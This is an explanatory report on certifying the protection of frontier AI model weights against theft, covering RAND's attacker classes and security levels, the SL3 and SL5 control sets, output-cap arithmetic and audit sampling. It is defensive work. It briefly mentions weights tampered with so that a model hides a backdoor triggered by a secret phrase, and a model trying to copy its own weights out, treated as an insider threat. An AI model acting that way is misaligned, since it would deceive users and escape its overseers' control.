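# Certifying the security of frontier model weights: required controls and tested resistance to theft

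## Model weights, their possible thieves, and the five security levels

A trained large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the developer then loads them onto servers that answer users' questions. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) fill terabytes of storage, but they are still a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

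Governments, customers and developers have reason to ask how well a company guards its weights. An assessor could answer with a certificate, a signed statement based on a check that the right protective measures are in place, on attempts by hired attackers to reach the weights, or on both. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation in the United States. The study sorts attackers into five classes, lists the ways they could steal weights, and describes five levels of protection.

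### What a thief gains, and from where

RAND focused on weights because developing them is so expensive. By the estimates it cited, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the data and the research on training methods. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout into which the weights fit, and a thief might infer it from their structure. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the study's first author, estimated that direct access to the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more when talent and infrastructure are included.

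The loss is also permanent. A company cannot cancel a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password, because the thief's copy runs on the thief's machines and needs nothing from the original. The thief can also share the copy, and once the weights are public, guarding the remaining copies has no further value. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

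RAND considered five environments in which copies of the weights must be guarded. Weights exist on the machines that train the model and in research environments where staff fine-tune or study it. The company runs further copies for its own use and for the public service that customers reach over the internet. In some arrangements, a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

Those are the copies that a security team knows about. Training also produces checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved along the way), administrators make backups, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget to delete it. RAND treated such leftovers as a separate attack route and gave precedents from other industries. At Uber, attackers exploited backups of user databases in a less secure, non-production environment. A thief got US Department of Veterans Affairs records on 17.5 million people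 by taking one employee's laptop. Even excellent protection of the main copy does not prevent theft if a neglected copy exists, so an assessor has to find the copies before judging how well the weights are protected.

The size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. A connection capped at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days to carry one terabyte, a long time for a theft to go unnoticed. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

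### Theft, tampering and know-how

RAND's framework is about theft, which it takes to include imitating a model. Without access to the file containing the weights, an outsider can send a model many queries and train a second model on the answers (distillation), or try to work out the weights from the answers (extraction).

Tampering is a separate harm from theft. It is an unauthorised change to the weights, training data or training code, for instance to make the model behave normally until it meets a secret phrase. Defences against theft and tampering overlap only partly. A cap on outgoing data obstructs someone who must move terabytes out, but does little against someone who needs to send a small change in. The remedies also differ, since an owner who notices tampering can restore a clean copy if one survives. RAND acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity is important but left it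 outside the study, along with the poisoning of training data, so a RAND level alone gives no assurance against tampering. An assessor who wants a certificate to cover tampering must add it to the criteria. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for facilities that could withstand the most advanced states, does aim to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of weights.

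Weights also differ from the know-how that went into making them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the RAND framework to this know-how, which includes training recipes, architectural ideas and methods of preparing data. A company can confine a weight file to a few servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it could be passed on in a brief conversation. Stolen weights are usable immediately, whereas a thief of know-how also needs computing power, data and engineers to act on it, but can then apply it to successive generations of models. The paper lists 44 routes of attack and gives know-how its own scale of five levels. A company might therefore reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how, and a certificate for one would not cover the other.

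### The attackers and their routes

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, industry security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. With their help, it compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of successful real-world use, if most experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public.

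The vectors fall into nine categories. Four of these, with 15 vectors between them, are what most people picture as hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. A fifth category has five vectors specific to AI, including distillation and extraction. The other 18 vectors belong to the four remaining categories, which are non-trivial access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees. Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, because a bribed engineer can steal the weights even if the developer's software is flawless.

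A theft would normally combine several vectors in a sequence of steps called an attack path. For example, an attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use the account to reach an internal network, and exploit a flaw there to open the storage system.

RAND then asked who could carry out such operations. It grouped attackers into five classes, which it called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defined each by an upper bound on the size of a single operation.

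| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has significant access |
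| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people across hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

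The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang, which RAND grouped together because defending against either costs about the same. The classes describe operations rather than countries, so the same state can appear in two of them. The top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 efforts for a handful of targets.

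Experts next scored every vector for every class. A score of 1 stands for up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 for 20 to 40 per cent, 3 for 40 to 60, 4 for 60 to 80, and 5 for more than 80. In the press release that accompanied the study, RAND (2024) picked out the discovery and exploitation of existing flaws in the machine-learning stack, the software and hardware on which models run. An amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of managing this and a top-priority state operation more than 80 per cent. A selection of RAND's scores shows how differently the vectors behave:

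| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws for which a patch already exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in the machine-learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
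| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading signals that hardware leaks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only widely available protections. Success means a step that directly helps the theft, which may be far short of the theft itself. The scores are therefore not the odds of stealing a frontier model. In one respect, they understate the danger, because attackers can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts with a 10 per cent chance each give about a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

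The scores are also judgements. RAND described each as a rough centre of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more closely on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. The scores are hard to estimate partly because the best evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, so anyone who counts only detected attacks will underestimate what states can do.

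### Five levels, each with an outcome and a list

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level is the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class. RAND then wrote a benchmark for each level, which is a list of concrete measures. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Outcome that defines it | Some measures on its benchmark list |
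|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, external reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
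| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on output rate, encryption of weights during use where available, four layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network, formally verified hardware components, eight layers |

The middle column describes what would happen in an attack, and the right-hand column lists what an organisation has installed. The claims about attacks are hedged, with "likely" at the lower levels and only "could plausibly be claimed" at SL5, a level that RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024. The difference between the columns matters for certification because an assessor can inspect the installed controls directly but can only gather evidence about the outcome of an attack.

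RAND started with a rule that assigns a measure against a given vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, planting an agent among job candidates scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so the rule first requires a defence against it at SL4. The rule tolerates some risk, since a score of 1 can mean anything up to a one-in-five chance. RAND then adjusted the lists through repeated rounds with experts to account for how measures interact and for the need for several lines of defence in case one fails. The method did not include attacking a system built to one of the lists.

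The link between the listed measures and resistance to theft therefore rests on expert opinion, and the experts agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. Views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Even where the experts agreed on which measures to include, they disagreed about which mattered most. They also left open the fundamental question of how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

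An organisation can therefore implement the listed measures without achieving the security they are meant to provide. For example, a developer might apply every SL3 measure its security team knows to apply but have an old, forgotten checkpoint on a research server, and a criminal group that found the server could steal the weights. A company can also omit a listed measure and reach the same goal in another way. RAND allowed for this and suggested using a benchmark to see whether an organisation consistently falls short of what experts expect at a level, which is a more modest use than certifying that the organisation has reached that level.

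RAND wrote that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform security teams' decisions rather than replace them. Its press release also described them as guidelines, not requirements. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of RAND report co-author Dan Lahav, calls the benchmarks preliminary and says that they "roughly achieve each level". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave much the same caution about their own lists in 2026. RAND also wrote that judging which real systems meet the requirements at all is challenging and even controversial.

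People have used the levels for more than they were meant for, understandably, because nothing else linked security measures to attackers so concretely. Others have since written fuller sets of controls for SL3 and SL5, and some ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic now use the scale. When someone claims that a developer "is at SL3", it helps to ask which column of the table they mean.

### Controls, audits, certificates and tests

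A control is a specific security measure. One example from RAND's SL3 list is multiparty authorisation, where an engineer who asks for access to the weights needs somebody else's approval. A standard is controls-based if an organisation can meet it by having a listed set of controls in place. RAND's lists borrow from existing ones. SL3 calls for the measures in SP 800-171, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and SL4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services.

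In an audit, an assessor checks against stated criteria whether controls exist and operate. To audit multiparty authorisation, the assessor might read the company's written rule to confirm that the control exists, then check fifty entries sampled from the access log for a second person's approval, for evidence that staff follow it.

This work can produce a certificate, a signed statement that a defined system met defined criteria on a date or over a period. For example, an assessor might certify that a developer's servers for running one named model met every item on the SL3 list on 1 March. The wording sets the certificate's scope, meaning the systems, sites, people and attacks it covers. Here the scope excludes the training infrastructure (the computers, networks, software and sites used to train the model) and any checkpoints stored there.

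Testers approach the same system from the attacker's side. A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems. Testers might spend two weeks probing the servers that answer customers' queries, then list every flaw they could exploit. A red-team test is an authorised attack with a set goal, using any route a real adversary might choose within agreed limits. A red team could start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to get a dummy file that represents the weights out of the company. If the team fails, the company can describe its protection as tested resistance, stating that attackers with a given level of skill, time and money did not succeed. RAND's definition of a level has the same form, since it also describes attackers and what they fail to do.

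RAND's lists of controls include tests, so certifying by controls and certifying by tests overlap. External reviews become mandatory at SL2. SL3 adds continuing penetration tests, including physical ones, and red-team exercises by an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the design and code and is told to pay attention to the weights. SL4 includes automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. An auditor using such a list will ask for proof that the red-team tests took place. However, RAND's summary lists specify the kind of team and the access it should have, but not what result counts as a pass, so a developer could meet the requirement even if its red team succeeded in stealing the weights.

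## Writing the standard as a list of required controls

RAND's 2024 lists are too brief to audit against. At SL3, for instance, the insider-threat programme takes up one line, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a company has one. Before anyone can certify a developer against such a list, someone has to turn each line into a requirement an assessor can check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) does this for the third level, with 262 controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a start on the fifth, with 43.

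Both groups worked from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, explains in its guidance on securing AI systems that US federal agencies generally follow NIST's risk management framework, under which they take their controls from this catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose the catalogue because high-security organisations already use it, and because readers can see at once what is new when a standard is written as changes to a familiar text.

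### From an attack to a requirement

Many entries in SP 800-53 have blanks for the organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organisation specifies which commands. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one use by filling in some of the blanks and adding guidance, without changing the original wording.

Suppose someone is writing an overlay to stop criminal gangs and insiders, which RAND classes as OC3. RAND's experts gave bribery a score of 4 for this class, so bribery belongs on the list of attack vectors. The author searches the catalogue for controls that would make one bribed employee less useful to a thief, and finds dual authorisation. The catalogue's wording does not mention model weights, so the author fills in the blank with "copying, exporting or decrypting weights". The author then writes "bribery"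 next to the control so later readers know why it is there.

That last step lets anyone check the list for vectors that no control addresses and for controls that companies would pay for without a stated purpose. If a company wants to substitute its own measure, the assessor can also use the record to see what the substitute has to stop. RAND has published a table of this kind for AI systems. One entry calls for encrypting weights and restricting access to authorised staff, and the threats it lists include model theft and model extraction.

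Linking a control to an attack does not show how much the control helps. Someone writing a standard could list eight weak measures against bribery, and the list would look thorough. The US government's FedRAMP programme tried to address this in its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology*. With a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it developed a way to score each SP 800-53 control on how well the control helps to protect against, detect and respond to current threats. The scoring ran from July 2019 to June 2020.

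General catalogues also rely on assumptions that may not hold in an AI data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveyed SP 800-53 and other widely used standards for such assumptions about a system's architecture, where in the system the defender can enforce rules, and how much the defender can see.

### RAND's list for the third level

RAND's SL3 set, published on 25 August 2026, lists 262 controls to address 31 attack vectors that are highly feasible for organised criminals or insiders. That is an average of more than eight controls per vector, and the real number is probably higher because a control such as access logging helps against many attacks.

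RAND designed the set so that a developer could introduce it in stages within six to twelve months, but this is an aim, not a record of how long any developer took. It is consistent with RAND's 2024 list of seven priorities, which RAND thought companies could achieve within a year, although none was in wide use at the time. They included gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them.

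RAND did not want anyone to treat the 2024 lists as a compliance regime, but it calls the 2026 set a standardised framework. An assessor could check a developer against the new set item by item, though a pass would not show that the developer could resist a criminal gang.

### The draft for the fifth level

Members of the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, wrote the SL5 draft. The acknowledgements name security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being named does not imply endorsement. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, puts the switch at three to six months.

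The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the draft for the highest level, has 43 controls across ten of the catalogue's families in its web edition, updated on 4 June. That is a sixth as many as RAND's set for SL3, because version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Fourteen of the 43 concern buying equipment and managing suppliers, and ten of those mostly refer the reader to SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chains. Most of the controls still missing will come from existing US government baselines, including Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. A developer that met all 43 would therefore not be at SL5, and a certificate against this draft would have to make that clear.

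The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to stop attackers in OC5, RAND's strongest class. It is written for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept cutting the model off from the outside world. The draft puts training, research and internal use on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. It also allows no publicly accessible components, so a model that customers reach over the internet could not meet these rules.

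This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for the machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and researchers may not write and run code interactively. Experiments that AI models write and execute take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider network. A hardware limit on outgoing data separates the two areas.

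The draft's building requirements follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. Any system with a network path to protected information must sit in a "Red Zone", a continuous enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling with shielding against radio signals. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, as are windows unless a safety code requires them. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material lies in the open, or within fifteen if it is in approved containers. An official body decides whether a government facility meets the rules, but the draft leaves that decision to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

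Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company rescreens staff every eighteen months at the lowest level and every thirteen at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

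The draft has no table that links each control to an attack, but the guidance under many of the controls gives the reason for them. Some examples show how the links run:

| Control | What the draft requires | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| PE-19(1) | Radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning | Reading computations from stray signals or power lines |
| SC-29 | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites | A flaw in one supplier's product |
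| AC-4(15) | Screening of all outside data that a model could take as input | Poisoned training data and malicious prompts |
| SR-9(1) | Anti-tamper measures while the chip is designed and made | A backdoor planted during manufacture |

Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the draft covers tampering as well as theft. It also aims to protect research secrets. It treats a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the system as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

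The draft acknowledges several unsolved problems. It requires companies to screen outside data for malicious content, but states that the best available methods do not suffice against sophisticated attackers. A developer could therefore meet this requirement in full and remain open to the attack it is meant to stop. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether any encryption can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. Nor does it settle how to screen foreign staff, or whether privacy law in California and Illinois permits the monitoring it calls for.

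RAND's work on secure inference data centres takes another approach to the same level, starting from the design of one facility that only runs finished models. The design divides the system strictly into parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check the critical components. RAND believes developers could build such facilities today with proven technology, whereas the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The two views are compatible because the facilities differ. RAND's design has fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so a research company that changes its code every day could not work inside it.

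### Three controls in detail

**Dual authorisation (AC-3(2))** is a procedural control that requires two people to approve an operation. The draft recommends it especially for operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one weight custodian to take part in any operation on weights. Software can enforce dual authorisation by waiting for a second approval. A company can also split a key between two people so that neither can decrypt anything alone, which is harder to get around because there is no single approval system to compromise.

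The draft's reason for requiring a second approval is that private companies cannot vet staff as governments can, so the standard should assume that some employee will turn out to be compromised. Two employees working together can still defeat the control, and the catalogue suggests rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder. The draft also lets each company choose which commands need a second approval. One developer might include every read of the weights and another only bulk copies, and both could truthfully claim to have the control.

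**Access control vestibules, PE-3(8).** The catalogue calls for vestibules at locations that the organisation chooses. For this control, the draft specifies the locations as all Red Zone entry and exit points. A vestibule is a small space between two interlocking doors. A person enters through the first door and proves their identity in more than one way, while sensors check that nobody has followed them in. This is meant to stop an intruder who follows an employee through a door or borrows an employee's pass.

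An assessor can check this control by walking around the building, but its wording still needs care. The filled-in blank covers entries and exits, but the guidance below it mentions only entries, so a company with an ordinary door at one exit could argue that it complies. A vestibule also does little to stop an authorised person from walking out with a storage device. Preventing that depends on other measures, such as the rule that two people must be present.

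**Hardware-enforced separation, SC-49.** The weights of a running model sit in the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Each accelerator is attached to a host, an ordinary computer that runs the operating system and assigns the accelerator its work. A host can normally read the accelerator's memory directly, so an attacker who takes over the host can steal the weights. The draft requires the accelerator itself to block this access, even from a host with full administrator rights.

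A related control, SC-8(1), requires the accelerator to cut off the host's access to the memory before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting whatever it will return before restoring that access. Otherwise, the host could briefly read the unencrypted data.

Developers cannot install this control themselves, because chip companies have to build it in before they finalise a design, years before delivery. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and vendors do not claim that commercial products withstand physical attack. Even with isolation, an attacker who controls the host might combine individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The draft describes a promising defence in which the chip's firmware checks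 the order of operations, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. It also tells companies to test a sample of chips before accepting delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read the memory. An assessor could ask for the results of those tests.

### NIST's own overlays

NIST is preparing its own overlays, but they are at an early stage. It published a concept paper in August 2025, and the most recent document on its project page is an annotated chapter outline from January 2026 (NIST, 2026). The outline covers predictive AI and was intended for discussion before a first public draft.

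On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The change followed an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The content did not change, so older references to COSAiS mean the same project. NIST plans five overlays, four of them for organisations that use or adapt various kinds of AI systems. The fifth, for developers, would matter most for certifying the security of weights, but the project page has no draft of it. An assessor who wants a detailed list written for weights has to turn to RAND or the task force.

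### How much the requirement leaves open

A standard can specify the measure a company must take, the result it must achieve, or the method it must use to decide what to do. Prescriptive requirements specify the measure. The SL5 draft contains several, such as a requirement for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. Anyone can check compliance by looking at the equipment, and every company that passes has done roughly the same thing. But a specification can go out of date, and a company that finds a better measure gets no credit for it.

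Outcome-based requirements state the result and leave the means to the company. For example, the first line of SC-7(10), the catalogue's control on moving data out without permission, simply requires organisations to prevent it. Such a requirement covers methods of theft nobody has thought of yet, and it is much closer to what a customer or government wants to know. But the best evidence an assessor could get that a company meets it would be that capable people tried to steal the data and failed.

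Under a risk-informed requirement, the company studies its own situation and sets the strength of the measure to match. The draft takes this approach to tamper protection on chips and to deciding how suspicious outside data must look before the company blocks it. It makes sense where threats differ between companies or where nobody knows the right setting. Its weakness is that the company under assessment decides what it must do to pass. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take a related approach to research secrets, describing the protection a given secret would need against a given attacker and letting organisations choose which secrets deserve it.

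The draft's most important choice of this kind is to let each company designate its own "covered models", the models its strictest rules apply to. A developer could therefore build flawless enclaves and leave its newest model outside them.

One control can mix all three types. SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent unauthorised transfers and to run tests at a frequency each organisation sets. The draft also prescribes a hardware cap on outgoing data, which the company calibrates to its own threat model. A certificate would need to state the cap and the test frequency, because "SC-7(10) met" alone would give a reader very little information.

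### A control that implies a number

The cap is unusual among controls because simple arithmetic turns it into a claim about theft. If a weight file has *N* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, and the connection lets out *r* bits per second, the time needed to send the whole file is

*t* = 8*Nb* / *r*,

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one megabit per second, this takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days. At one gigabit per second, it takes about 2.2 hours. (RAND's 2024 example of eleven days assumed one mega*byte* per second, which is eight times as fast as one megabit.)

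| Outbound cap | One byte per parameter (1 TB) | Half a byte per parameter (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |

A standard's author can also choose how long a theft should take and solve the formula for the cap. For the theft of one terabyte to take a full year, the cap would have to be about a quarter of a megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a cap that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" and list the threshold as an open question.

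The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes the thief can use the whole connection the entire time. It also holds even if nobody notices the theft, which is why the paper recommends enforcing the cap in hardware and treating it as the last line of defence. Monitoring can only add to the protection the cap provides.

In other respects, the calculation is optimistic. It assumes no compression; the right-hand column of the table shows the result if a thief can halve the size of the weights and still have a useful model. It also assumes the thief has no other way to get the weights out. But the draft requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, and someone could carry a terabyte out of the building in minutes. The 93-day estimate therefore depends on the guards, the second approver and whoever holds the encryption keys. If two enclaves hold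 the same model, a thief with access to both could take half the file from each and finish in half the time.

A low cap also restricts the developer's own work. One megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens of plain text per second, assuming four bytes per token. A thousand AI agents each sending out fifty tokens a second would exceed it. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or moving systems that need a lot of data inside. It also says that the method works only while models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the sites would have to exchange updates on physical media.

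No such calculation is possible for staff training. The catalogue includes awareness training for employees in its discussion of insider-threat programmes, and an assessor can establish that, for example, 98 per cent of staff completed the course. But that figure cannot be converted into a number of days or the cost of an attack. A company could send its staff fake phishing messages and count how many gave up a password, but that would be a test result, and it would apply only to those employees and those messages. Dual authorisation is an intermediate case. A thief who relies only on bribery would need at least two accomplices, but the requirement does not show how hard the second would be to find.

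## Auditing the controls and reading the certificate

An auditor first has to decide which parts of a system the audit covers, because nobody will check the rest. Most audit reports go only to customers, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has put one of its own online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers a single platform, which METR uses to run its tests. The scope includes the platform's data stores and the tools that manage its passwords and keys, but excludes non-production accounts and the sandboxes where engineers try out code.

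METR doesn't train frontier models, so leaving these out may matter little. At a company that does train them, the same exclusion could leave research environments that hold copies of the weights out of the audit. An auditor concerned with weights would do better to list every known copy first, then set the audit's scope to include every machine and person that can reach one.

METR also rents its computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The auditor did not examine Amazon's controls and assumed that AWS guards its data centres and destroys old hardware properly. Anyone who wants to check this needs Amazon's own audit report, which METR's management reviews every year. Frontier developers rent computing power too, so a customer may need two or three reports to follow one set of weights from training to public use, and should check that together the reports cover every duty.

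The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to confirm that a developer's independent assessments cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

### Collecting evidence

The auditor needs a complete list, called the population, of everything within the scope that a control applies to, such as every model or every access request. A company can leave items off by accident or on purpose, so the auditor compares the list with records from other systems. For its secure-development control, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors obtain an inventory of all models developed or modified during the period and check it against training logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines. A model that appears in the training logs but not in the inventory is worth investigating because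 its checkpoints may be stored somewhere unprotected.

*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), usually known as SP 800-53A, is NIST's companion to its catalogue of controls. Its three assessment methods are examining documents, equipment and activities; interviewing the people involved; and testing whether a mechanism or procedure behaves as it should. When NIST announced the 2021 draft, it warned that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork produced to get through an inspection.

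The three methods help answer different questions about a control. A simple control is METR's rule that operations staff must remove a departing staff member's access to every system in scope within three days.

- Is the rule well designed? Three days may be fine for someone who retires, but it gives an angry researcher a long weekend with the company's files. The auditor can judge this from the written rule.
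- Has the company installed it? The auditor looks for the checklist that staff follow, asks who is responsible, and watches that person close an account.
- Has it worked throughout the period? The auditor takes the names of everyone who left that year and compares each departure date with the date on which the account closed.

A company can pass on the first two questions and fail the third. For the final edition of its guide, NIST adds the more demanding aim of verifying that controls achieve the desired security outcomes, and a list of closed accounts is weak evidence that they do.

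### Two-person approval, from policy to log

Suppose a developer's policy says that no one may read, copy or export model weights until a second authorised person has approved the request. An auditor wants to know whether the developer follows this rule in practice.

She begins with the policy and the settings of the software that enforces it. The software rejects any request approved by the same account that made it. But the staff list shows that three engineers each have both an ordinary account and an administrator account, so any of them could approve their own requests. She can find this design flaw from the policy, settings and staff list alone.

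Next, she interviews some approvers separately and asks what they check before approving a request. One says he reads the stated reason and compares it with the project plan. Another says he approves whatever his team sends because requests arrive all day. Their log entries are identical, so she could not tell from the log alone that the second approver adds almost nothing.

The auditor then tests the control by having an engineer request a dummy weight file, try to open it before anyone approves the request, and then try to approve the request from a second account. If the company has fixed the flaw, both attempts fail, and she knows that the control worked on the day of her visit.

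To find out whether it worked all year, she turns to the log, which holds 5,000 requests. She draws 50 at random. For each, she checks that two different people took part, that the approval came before the access, and that both people were authorised on that date. All 50 are in order. How reassuring this is depends on how many bad entries the log contains:

| Bad entries among 5,000 | Chance that a random sample of 50 contains none |
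|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 250 | 8% |

The sample would probably reveal the problem if staff ignored the control one time in twenty, but it would almost certainly miss a single improper copy, which is all a thief needs. Because this control leaves electronic records, the auditor can ask for the whole log and have software check all 5,000 entries. She should also ask for a list of every time the storage system released the weights, because a release with no matching approval means someone bypassed the control.

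Even a full check can miss a theft. If a thief bribes both the engineer and the approver, or steals the approver's login, the entries will look normal. If an administrator can also edit the storage records, the lack of an entry doesn't prove that no access took place. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. Companies often keep an emergency account for this reason, and the auditor should ask who used it and when. The log also doesn't cover copies outside the approval system.

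METR's report describes a related control on its software. Someone other than the author must approve each change, and the version history keeps a permanent record. An auditor could test this control in a similar way. At a developer, such a control would mainly protect training code from tampering.

### What the main certificates attest

An audit like this can end in several kinds of signed statement. One is a SOC 2 report, which accounting firms write under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Another is a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A third is FedRAMP approval, which lets US federal agencies use a cloud service.

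| | What it attests | Who signs | Time covered | Penetration testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
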